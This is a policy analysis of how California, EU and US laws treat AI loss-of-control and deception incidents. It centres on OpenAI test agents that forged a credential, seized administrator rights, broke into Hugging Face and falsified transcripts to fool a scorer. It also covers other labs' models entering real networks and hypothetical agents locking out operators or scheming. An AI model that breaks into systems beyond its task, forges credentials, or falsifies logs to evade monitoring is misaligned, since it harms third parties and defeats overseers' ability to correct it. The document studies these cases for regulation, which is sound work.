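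The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts for rule-breaking and disqualify cheats, which is a kind of monitoring. The false entries also ended up in the real transcripts, which OpenAI and the outside investigators later needed to reconstruct the attack. A better argument for OpenAI is that a scorer is neither a control nor monitoring, which would probably be right if this one only awarded points.

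An episode from June avoids the problem of the scorer. According to OpenAI, agents used a forged credential to help gain their administrator rights over the package server. The forgery directly targeted one of the company's own security controls. A great deal of hacking involves feeding a computer false information, and a court might worry that "deceptive" would add nothing if it covered all of it, but forgery is close to the core of what the word means.

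The last condition is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to satisfy, since the intrusion caused limited financial harm and nothing close to mass casualties. The August findings strengthen the case for a report, because a model that can falsify its own logs is harder to catch, and these agents shared the method with hundreds of others during the same days they were breaking into another company.

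But every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious test. None hid any of the attack, and the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which the transcripts recorded. The investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they warn that it made errors and might have misled them. The statute requires the manner of the deception to demonstrate the increase in risk, so a suspicion of subtler tampering would not be enough.

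The intrusion therefore probably involved deception in SB 53's sense, which was in doubt in July. It is still unclear whether that deception showed a large enough increase in catastrophic risk. A cautious developer would have filed a report, but a developer that chose not to would have a credible defence.

The start of the 15-day reporting period is uncertain too. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it realized its agents were involved in the breach, the report was due by 4 August. If it discovered a *critical safety* incident only when it learned of the deception, the period began later, at the latest on 26 August, when the investigators published their findings.

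### Whether the exception for evaluations applies

KQED gives a simpler reason why OpenAI had nothing to report, namely that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation the company was running. Mission Local likewise describes reportable incidents as ones that happen "outside of an evaluation". If that were right, the falsified logs would not affect whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

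The statute is narrower than either account, because its exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on assigned programs, so the exception does not cover it. Arnold and Llerena reached the same view in July. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were instructed to stay within one intended method, which supports this reading. OpenAI also had not intended to set the impossible tasks that drove the agents to cheat.

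OpenAI could answer that some deception is to be expected in a hacking test, since the test involves subverting security controls. But expecting a side effect is different from designing a test to produce it. ExploitGym is designed for a model to defeat the controls of a target program, not the controls that keep the model in its test environment.

The exception also applies only to the deception category. If an agent escaped from an evaluation and injured someone, the developer would have to report the injury whatever the evaluation was for. KQED and Mission Local may be right that the intrusion was not reportable, but the evaluation exception is not the reason. The administrator rights on the package server, the break-in at Hugging Face and the falsified logs all came from evaluations, so exempting all evaluations would leave the deception category with very little to cover.

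### The state's finding

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the incident reports, gave the state's position at the hearing on 10 August. He said that in these cases "there was no attacker" and no human had directed the intrusions, and he called them misalignment events. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether developers had filed any reports through the state's portal. Snow answered that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the OpenAI event "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53.

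The finding is weaker evidence than it seems. Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings about the logs. "Threshold" is also an odd word for the deception category, which has no fixed number of casualties or dollars. When Bauer-Kahan listed the requirements, she named a threshold for spending, injury or death to 50 people, and a billion dollars in damage, and Snow did not add deception. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing had also left it out. The exchange does not show whether Cal OES had considered deception and rejected it, or had not considered it.

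Bauer-Kahan also made the law sound narrower than it is. She said a loss of control would have to foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. That is the standard for catastrophic risk, whereas a loss of control is reportable if it injures one person. Her conclusion that the law leaves "gaping holes" doesn't depend on this mistake, since the intrusion injured nobody.

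Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is sensible as a general principle. An office concerned with catastrophic AI risk may not need to know when a criminal tricks an AI company's employee into revealing a password. But an AI model carried out the Hugging Face intrusion against its developer's wishes, and critics of the law want reports of that much smaller class of incidents.

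The state might also say that the public learned what happened even though no law required disclosure. OpenAI's voluntary report is 37 pages long, according to Fortune, while SB 53 requires little more than a date and a short description. Bauer-Kahan herself thought the companies' own disclosures were probably more useful than anything the law would have produced.

Voluntary disclosure has been patchy, though. Hugging Face made the breach public five days before OpenAI did. In September, Mission Local cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. A company that volunteers information also decides what outsiders may examine. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the security compromise. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the investigators'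 report, although they say the report notes any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the event, because there were several "pathways" to trigger the bill. The enrolled text largely supports his view. The bill would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours. It defined these as incidents that demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm by one of four means, two of which fit what happened at OpenAI.

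One was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". OpenAI's researchers, who were the users here, had not requested anything like an attack on Hugging Face. Many agents joined at the request of other agents, which complicates the matter slightly. Wijk and colleagues note that some may have taken these messages for instructions, and that one OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. But a court would be unlikely to treat one copy of a model as the "user" of another, because that would let any group of agents authorize its own behavior.

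The other was "the critical failure of technical or administrative controls". Both kinds of control failed, because the agents escaped a system OpenAI had built to contain them and the people who could have stopped them in June did not.

It is less certain that the incident meets the condition about risk. Arnold and Llerena's objection to the deception category applies here too, because a break-in with modest losses is far from mass casualties or $500 million in damage. But SB 1047's condition was easier to satisfy. The increase in risk had to be demonstrable but not "material", and the whole incident could serve as evidence of it, whereas under SB 53 the deception itself must demonstrate the risk. Several hundred agents breaking into a company's production systems without being asked is better evidence of danger than small trial falsifications in some of their transcripts.

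Wiener's claim is therefore probably right if OpenAI spent more than $100 million training the models, because SB 1047 covered only models above that threshold.

Whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack is a separate question. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the bill could have required audits and measures against such losses of control. An auditor might well have questioned a server that every agent could write to. The bill's best-known requirement, the ability to shut a model down, would have made less difference, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but did not realize in time that it should.

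### Other intrusions in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru, who represented the company at the August hearing, stressed that Claude had not broken out of the test environment. An outside contractor had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, and the model had been told that it had no internet access. The three organizations had names very similar to those of the tests' fictional targets.

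These cases are closer to the line between misalignment and malfunction. By Guru's account, the models believed they were still in the exercise, so they were attempting the assigned task on the wrong target. That makes it hard to say they evaded anyone's control, and nothing in her account suggests deception. The cyberattack part of the autonomous-conduct clause fits better, because it does not depend on the model knowing whose system it is in. None of the three cases was a critical safety incident, since the damage was far below a billion dollars and she reported no injuries.

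Guru added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If she meant this in the legal sense, SB 53 would not have applied to that model even if it had killed someone. She suggested that legislators reconsider the computing power threshold for frontier models.

Meta disclosed a similar intrusion at about the same time. Snow grouped it with the others as a case in which a system in training or testing entered a real business's network with no attacker directing it. On those facts, too, the model's conduct may match the autonomous-conduct clause, but without an injury or a huge loss, the developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer in a way that meets all the conditions.

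Some of the most serious consequences of an intrusion would not count under these definitions. Suppose that agents looking for test data entered a public health insurer's database and read the medical records of five million patients. The patients would lose their privacy without being injured or losing property, and the insurer's repair bill would probably be in the millions. The developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report the intrusion unless the agents also deceived it, although data breach laws might require someone to tell the patients.

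### Proposals to widen the duty

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protection throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal security, Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports.

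This wording fits the Hugging Face intrusion, but is perhaps too narrow. It would not cover an agent that bypassed security controls and wiped a supplier's database without reading it, because that would expose nothing confidential. More importantly, the proposal would require monitoring, and OpenAI already had some. The alert of 27 June led its staff to the right evaluation, and they let it continue. A monitoring duty would have changed little unless it also required the developer to act on or report what it found.

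*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a different objection from Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company. He said such requirements could protect established firms by raising costs for smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI has said that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura's objection has force if the duty applies to every frontier developer, but much less if legislators limit it to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53 already does with its heavier obligations.

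Arnold and Llerena would instead change what triggers a report. Developers would have to report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would still be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. A state agency could refine the categories by regulation and investigate when a report left important questions open. To limit the burden, developers could send a brief notice while still dealing with an incident and provide the details afterwards, and could report less urgent events periodically.

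Their approach gives a regulator more discretion, which developers may dislike, and "unexpected" is a vague trigger because AI so often behaves in ways its developers did not expect. But the approach has the advantage of covering events that no one has thought to list, such as 1,200 agents organizing themselves on a package server.

The table compares how the texts and proposals would treat four events. The last is invented.

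| Event | SB 53 | SB 1047's safety incident | OpenAI's monitoring proposal | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take administrator rights over OpenAI's own server | doubtful, through the forged credential | arguable | not covered, as no third party is involved | report |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | doubtful, through the falsified logs | probably a report | covered, but with no report | report |
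| Claude enters three real networks by mistake | no report | doubtful | covered if it exposed confidential data | report |
| An agent wipes a supplier's data without reading it | no report | arguable | not covered | report |

Legislators have been less specific. Snow told the hearing that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change. In early September, Wiener joined Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois in calling on AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A pact would be voluntary and would not amend any statute. Representative Ro Khanna opposed SB 1047 and told Mission Local that he did not regret it. He prefers a federal institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, the training method he blames for the incident.

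The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* points out that OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. Bills that had not passed by the end of August lapsed, so further proposals have to start again in the legislature that convenes in December 2026. The governor's office told Mission Local in September that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but did not commit to a particular update. The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January 2027, will have the same problem because they require reports of the same four kinds of incident.

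### The attorney general and ordinary law

Mission Local reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the intrusion. He can investigate even if the intrusion was not a critical safety incident, because SB 53 lets him seek penalties if a large developer has broken its own published framework. He can also enforce the state's general law against unlawful and unfair business practices.

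Criminal law is less likely to apply. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That act applies to someone who intentionally enters a computer without permission, and California's equivalent applies to someone who does so knowingly. No one at OpenAI seems to have done either. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked who should be liable for an attack that would be a crime if a person had committed it.

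Civil law partly covers the intrusion, because a negligence claim does not require intent to cause harm. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and California's rule on autonomous systems would bar OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents had acted on their own. The message board in May, the alert in June and the decision to resume testing on 7 July would all be evidence against the company. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any of them to the state at the time, unless the forged credential counted as deception.

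## European and federal texts that name loss of control directly

California's emergency office decided that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold in SB 53. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. The rules it applies treat loss of control as a risk in its own right, and it has questioned OpenAI under them about the company's recent incidents. A bill in the US Senate would define loss of control in seven ways. Texts that name loss of control define a danger by its source rather than by the harm that results. SB 53 combines the two approaches, because its clause on evading control names a source but applies only if an extreme outcome could follow.

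### Systemic risk in the AI Act

Article 3 of the AI Act, which defines the Act's terms, does not mention loss of control. The heaviest duties on general-purpose models depend on the term "systemic risk". The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the businesses that build products on a model.

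The European definition defines harm by its outcome but sets no numerical threshold, such as a number of deaths, and it doesn't require a human attacker. It also fits some kinds of misalignment better than California's SB 53, which requires a single incident. The bookkeeping agents' many small thefts would probably fall outside SB 53's definition, whereas a flaw that reaches every customer through copies of one model is close to the standard case under the European one.

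A developer's best argument is that misalignment is not "specific to" advanced models, because disobedience is a tendency rather than a capability, and weaker models disobey too. The act counts a capability as high-impact only if it matches or exceeds what the most advanced models can do. But the act also defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A weak model that ignores its instructions might ruin a spreadsheet, while one that can also break into a power company could black out a region. The risk of a blackout therefore depends on advanced capabilities, even if both models disobey for the same reason.

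Recital 110, in the act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading because it mentions unintended problems of control alongside intentional misuse. The recital is more specific than New York's legislative findings. Like them, it imposes no duties but helps courts interpret the law.

### Whether "directly or indirectly" is neutral about the actor

Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 3, an AI system's "incident or malfunctioning" is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results:

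- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough, whereas SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires 51 deaths or serious injuries.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" concerns the length of the causal chain. An agent leads to a blackout directly if it disables a grid's protective relays itself, and a model leads to one indirectly if it tells a saboteur which relays to disable. The saboteur's decision does not break the chain. RAISE as first passed set extra conditions for harm by an intervening human actor. The European definition has none, so in this respect it treats harm the same way whether an AI or a person carries out the final act.

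The words before the phrase cover misalignment slightly more securely than misuse. If a model disables the relays against its instructions, the regulator could call that either an incident or a malfunction. A model that does exactly what the saboteur asks has not malfunctioned, so the regulator would have to call his use of it an "incident", which the act does not define. Few regulators, however, would deny that a fatal attack was an incident.

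The word "irreversible" is a bigger obstacle. Engineers can usually restore power within days, so a blackout is hard to call irreversible, whoever caused it. The outage in the earlier example would more easily qualify as serious harm to property. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems but expressly excludes the separate duty for general-purpose models.

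### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explicitly names loss of control. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs must always assess four "specified" systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. According to the chapter, loss of control may emerge from misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, resistance to changed goals or "power-seeking behaviour".

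The entries on weapons and cyberattacks mention "malicious actors" only as examples, because the chapter's glossary makes every list that follows "including" non-exhaustive. The entry on biological harm also covers accidents, which settles a case that SB 53 leaves open, in which an agent grows a pathogen to test an air filter and the pathogen escapes. The entry applies whether or not the agent made a weapon.

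A signatory must also consider where each risk comes from. The chapter lists a model's capabilities, its propensities and its circumstances, such as its access to tools and the level of human oversight. The propensities include:

- misalignment with human intent
- harmful resistance to having its goals modified
- "colluding" with other AI systems
- "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have

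Lawlessness serves much the same purpose as SB 53's list of crimes, but it doesn't require a particular offence or an imagined state of mind. The agent that burned down an oil terminal to avoid an inspection would display lawlessness, even though SB 53's list doesn't include arson.

For each of the four risks, the signatory must write scenarios of how the harm might occur, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too, and the tests must minimize the chance that the model deceives its testers.

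For the water utility, one scenario would be an agent that locks out its operators because they keep overriding it. A test could give the model a cost target, have a simulated operator block the cheapest method, and leave a password within reach. The test would provide evidence of the model's propensity, through how often it took the password, and of its capability, through whether it could use the password successfully.

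The chapter is weaker on what a signatory must do with evidence of propensity. Tests must examine the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and "and/or" arguably lets the signatory choose among them. The signatory also sets the risk levels it uses to decide what is acceptable, which it must define by capabilities and "may additionally" define by propensities. It must therefore assess loss of control, but could set the limit of acceptable risk by capabilities alone.

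The chapter also gives signatories five days to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and a model's copying of its own weights. But a breach is not one of the four results in Article 3, and under the chapter's glossary, the act's definitions prevail. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and did no serious harm to property, so no deadline applied. That argument is reasonable, but it would mean the deadline seldom applied to stolen or escaped weights, since their removal rarely hurts anyone by itself.

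The chapter defines near misses as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A signatory does not have to file a separate report on a near miss, but it may still have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on the model. For example, if a model repeatedly gave itself administrator rights overnight, and the signatory had reasonable grounds to think this undermined its safety case, the signatory would have to revise that case even if nobody was hurt.

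### A voluntary code under a binding act

The code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may use other appropriate methods to show that they comply with the act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code, X had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

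A provider that refuses to sign must still assess systemic risk, because the act itself requires it. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission holds that all providers of the most advanced models must address loss of control. Meta, which did not sign, could contest that reading in court, but a signatory would struggle to do so after promising to assess this risk.

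Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One group of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data.

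OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeats that report but notes that The Next Web had not independently verified it. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

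By late November the Commission had gone back to both companies to ask how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It was still gathering information at that point, and several civil society groups have urged it to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary, and to build its own capacity to check what companies declare about themselves. The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and both a member of the European Parliament who negotiated the act and an independent researcher think that is too few.

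### Models that escape during testing

The act may not apply to the incidents that prompted these questions, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all happened during tests. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' real systems during a cybersecurity exercise, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

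Four members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules do not cover the research, testing and development phase. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that the law can apply "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

The wording favours the parliamentarians where a model has never been on sale, because it contains no exception for an unreleased model that escapes. A court would have to add one. The exclusion is much weaker where a company tests a model it already sells. A few of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. If that model was on the European market, the Commission has a basis for its questions without relying on Regnier's broader claim.

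Signatories of the code have promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the code is voluntary and exists to help companies comply with the act, so it cannot extend what the act covers. If the exclusion applies, the promise may be of little use in an enforcement case until the model goes on sale.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025, the day Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Their bill goes further than the European code in putting misaligned conduct into binding definitions. A "loss-of-control scenario" is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

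- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its human designers or operators set
- changes operating rules or safety constraints without authorization
- operates beyond the scope they intended
- pursues goals different from those they intended
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity"

The bill separately defines "scheming behavior" as behavior to deceive human designers or operators, including by hiding a system's "true capabilities and objectives" or trying to subvert oversight. Both count as an "adverse AI incident", a category that also covers weaponization by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and attempts at any of these.

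The bill sets no severity threshold for any of this. The model that took administrator rights overnight would be in a loss-of-control scenario as soon as it exceeded its intended scope. So would the agents at OpenAI, whose instructions limited each of them to one flaw in one program. The falsified logs are a less certain example of scheming, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and the bill refers to deceiving humans. The state of the transcripts would matter less under this bill than under SB 53, because the intrusion qualifies as loss of control without any deception.

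The drawback is that this wording is very broad, and only the last item on the list mentions harm. A chatbot that writes 130 words when its operator asked for 100 has behaved contrary to its instructions. So has the model that misread a unit at the water utility, although that was a plain malfunction.

The breadth of these definitions may be tolerable for the bill's purpose, because they determine what the Department of Energy tests for and do not require anyone to report an incident or pay for one. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part in an evaluation program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a model without complying, and each day of violation would cost at least $1 million. A testing program can record trivial disobedience and serious sabotage separately, but a reporting duty with the same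 definitions would send the state large numbers of notices about trivial failures, such as a model ignoring a requested word count.

BillTrack50 lists no action on the bill since the day it was introduced, when it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

### Later federal proposals

After the Hugging Face intrusion, members of Congress proposed several other measures. Press accounts mostly describe the powers these measures would create and give less detail about how the measures define misaligned conduct.

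| Proposal | What it would do | Status in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" | introduced in July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | require developers to be able to suspend or shut down advanced systems | introduced in July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | have the federal standards institute develop ways to find and control AI agents | announced, not introduced |
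| Ban on "superintelligence" | permanently forbid systems that match human performance or could dominate humans | announced, not introduced |

These descriptions come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown duty is attractive because it can be applied without knowing why a model is misbehaving, but somebody has to notice the misbehavior first.

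Senate leaders were also negotiating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable, and its article *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) says the measure is unlikely to pass because President Trump opposes new rules. The measure would also block states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. Such a duty could cover misalignment without naming it, but developers and regulators would then argue about which precautions against it are reasonable. As of early December, no comprehensive federal law had passed.

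### Naming a source and naming an outcome

The table applies the European and Senate definitions to four of the earlier cases.

| Case | Serious incident, AI Act | Loss of control, code | Loss-of-control scenario, Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model misreads a unit and hundreds fall seriously ill | yes | no, if a correction would have worked | yes |
| An agent gives itself administrator rights and harms nobody | no | evidence of the risk | yes |
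| A saboteur directs a model that blacks out a region | yes, if the damage is serious | no, but covered as cyber offence | only if the model breaks its designers' rules |
| Nobody can run a dam without its model any longer, and 70 people drown | yes | yes | probably not |

When a definition names the source of the harm, courts can avoid some difficult inferences. To apply SB 53's autonomous-conduct clause to the relay agent, a court might have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would be guilty of murder. Under the Senate bill, it would ask whether the agent exceeded its instructions, which it could usually determine from the task description and the log. The court could also apply this test to the agent's conduct on the first night, before any tree fell on a power line.

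But some of the sources of loss of control that these texts name are harder to prove than a crime. Suppose a regulator wants to show that the model that hid a flaw in insulin pump software was pursuing "goals that are different from those intended". The fact that the model disguised the flaw is good evidence. If it had left the same flaw in plain sight, the regulator would have no accepted test for telling a hidden aim from a bug. Ninety death certificates would prove the outcome in either case, though the regulator would still have to connect the deaths to the software.

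"Human intent" can also mean the intentions of several people. The mining company's model was aligned with its user but not its developer, because it kept the fans running as the user wanted and did not stop when the developer commanded it to. The Senate bill refers to "designers or operators" without ranking them, so a model given conflicting orders by the two would be in a loss-of-control scenario whichever order it followed.

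Drafters can avoid part of this difficulty by describing conduct instead of aims. An engineer can find an unauthorized change to a safety constraint in a log. The European code similarly defines deception as behavior that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, which researchers can measure without knowing the model's aims. The weakness is that a model that confidently invents facts also systematically produces false beliefs, although the code lists invention as a separate propensity.

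A list of bad conduct by models does not cover the dam case, because the model there followed its instructions to the end. The European code covers it because its definition is based on what people can still do. Outcome definitions also cover it, unless they list the ways the harm must come about, as SB 53 does.

SB 53 and the AI Act both require large developers to assess the risk of harm that has not yet occurred. Critics often object that outcome definitions take effect too late, but this applies to duties to report past harm, even when the threshold is a single death, and not to duties to assess risk. A weakness of outcome definitions is that they don't specify which causes of harm a developer must consider. A company could write a long framework on mass poisoning that considers only terrorists, and the state would have to prove that poisoning by the model itself was foreseeable before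 it could call the framework incomplete. The European code lists loss of control as one of four required subjects, so if a company that signed it left the subject out, an official could see the omission from the table of contents.

Assessment rules are clearly better when they name the source of harm. Vague terms do limited damage there, because a developer that misjudges whether some behavior is "power-seeking" has still examined it. Reporting duties need terms that an engineer can apply quickly, such as disabled monitoring, unauthorized access or a refused shutdown. Penalties are best tied to outcomes, because a company should know in advance what it can be penalized for and a court should not have to decide what a model's goal was. No current law combines the three approaches in this way. The European rules come closest, but a company may decline to sign the part that names loss of control.

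## Inability arguments and the human misuser they assume

A law that requires developers to assess a harm without naming its causes lets them choose what to test. A developer might test only whether its model could help a human attacker and, if it could not, conclude that the model is too weak to cause the harm at all. The claim that a model lacks the capability to cause a given harm is called an inability argument. Testing whether a model could help an attacker may support this argument well for misuse but provide little evidence about what the model could do on its own initiative. SB 53 covers both misuse and harm that a model causes on its own initiative.

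### From a harm to a test result

An inability argument is one form of safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. It quotes a definition that ties safety to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a safety case for a chatbot would not automatically cover the same model when it runs a water plant.

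Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to AI catastrophes. Applied to the poisoned town, their inability argument would run as follows:

1. The developer names the harm, which is a mass poisoning through a public water supply.
2. Its testers list the ways in which a user or the model could bring this about, such as breaking into a utility's control system and shutting off disinfection.
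3. They design harmless "proxy tasks" that the model would have to manage in order to succeed, such as finding a security flaw in a copy of the control software.
4. They train the model on examples of people doing these tasks, then test it.
5. If the model still fails, the developer infers that it cannot carry out the plans on the list and so cannot cause the harm.

The last step depends on several assumptions. The extra training must have brought out everything the model can do, which researchers call eliciting its capabilities. The model must not acquire the missing skill while customers are using it. The testers must also be about as good at inventing plans as an attacker or the model would be. Because these assumptions are hard to confirm, Clymer and colleagues want developers to show a margin of safety by showing that the model fails even at much easier versions of the tasks.

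They explain the idea by comparing the model to someone who might steal a diamond. An infant cannot steal it under any circumstances, which corresponds to an inability argument. A robber cannot steal it while he is in jail, which corresponds to a control argument. A robber who is strongly committed to obeying the law could steal it but will not, which corresponds to a trustworthiness argument.

This original version of the argument covered more than misuse. In one of its examples, a terrorist asks a chatbot for bioweapon instructions, and the proxy task is to answer more than half of a set of relevant questions correctly. In another, a model earns money and copies itself across the internet until it has considerable resources, and the proxy task is to set up an account on an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

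Researchers narrowed the method when they worked it out in detail for hacking. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes each risk by a threat actor, a method of attack and a target. Its main example is a person without technical expertise who uses a model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tries to show that the model "cannot uplift" this person, meaning it cannot raise that person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up, or beyond. The proxy tasks are puzzles that require finding a hidden string of characters in a vulnerable system.

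The template treats loss of control as a subject for a separate safety case. Goemans and colleagues suggested that later research could consider AI systems that act autonomously instead of assisting a human, but called such capabilities speculative.

Google DeepMind addressed part of that subject in 2025 with a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used that safety case to try out their own method in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. In their trial, a fictional robotics company decides whether to let an AI agent write code for robots that work alongside people. The method can therefore be applied to misalignment if the developer chooses to do so.

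### The exemption in SB 1047

Early versions of SB 1047 gave inability arguments legal force. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March text, a developer had to decide before training a very large model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". In April the California Legislature made this step optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption".

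To qualify, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Before training, it could do this by showing that the planned model would be no more capable than a smaller model that clearly lacked such capabilities, or than another exempt model. After training, it could rely on tests. For an exempt model, the developer did not need a safety protocol, a way to shut the model down or a yearly certificate of compliance. Under the bill, an escape of an exempt model's weights would not in itself have been a reportable incident.

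The bill's coverage depended on its definition of "hazardous capability". It defined this as a model's capability "to be used to enable" one of four kinds of harm in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without access to such a model. Both phrases suggest a person with a harmful aim who uses the model as a tool. But one of the four harms was damage by a model that "autonomously engages" in criminal conduct. A developer therefore had to ask whether somebody could use the model to enable something the model would do by itself.

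A court could have made sense of this by treating anyone who runs an agent as its user, so that running the agent enables whatever damage it does. The bill's ban on training supports that reading, because it covered a model that might use its own hazardous capabilities. The comparison with a world without the model causes more trouble, as it did with the stabbing robot. If a model might disable a grid's protective relays unprompted, its developer could argue that a former employee with the right passwords could do the same without AI, and that the capability was therefore not hazardous. That argument would rest on evidence about what people can do, even though the danger came from the model.

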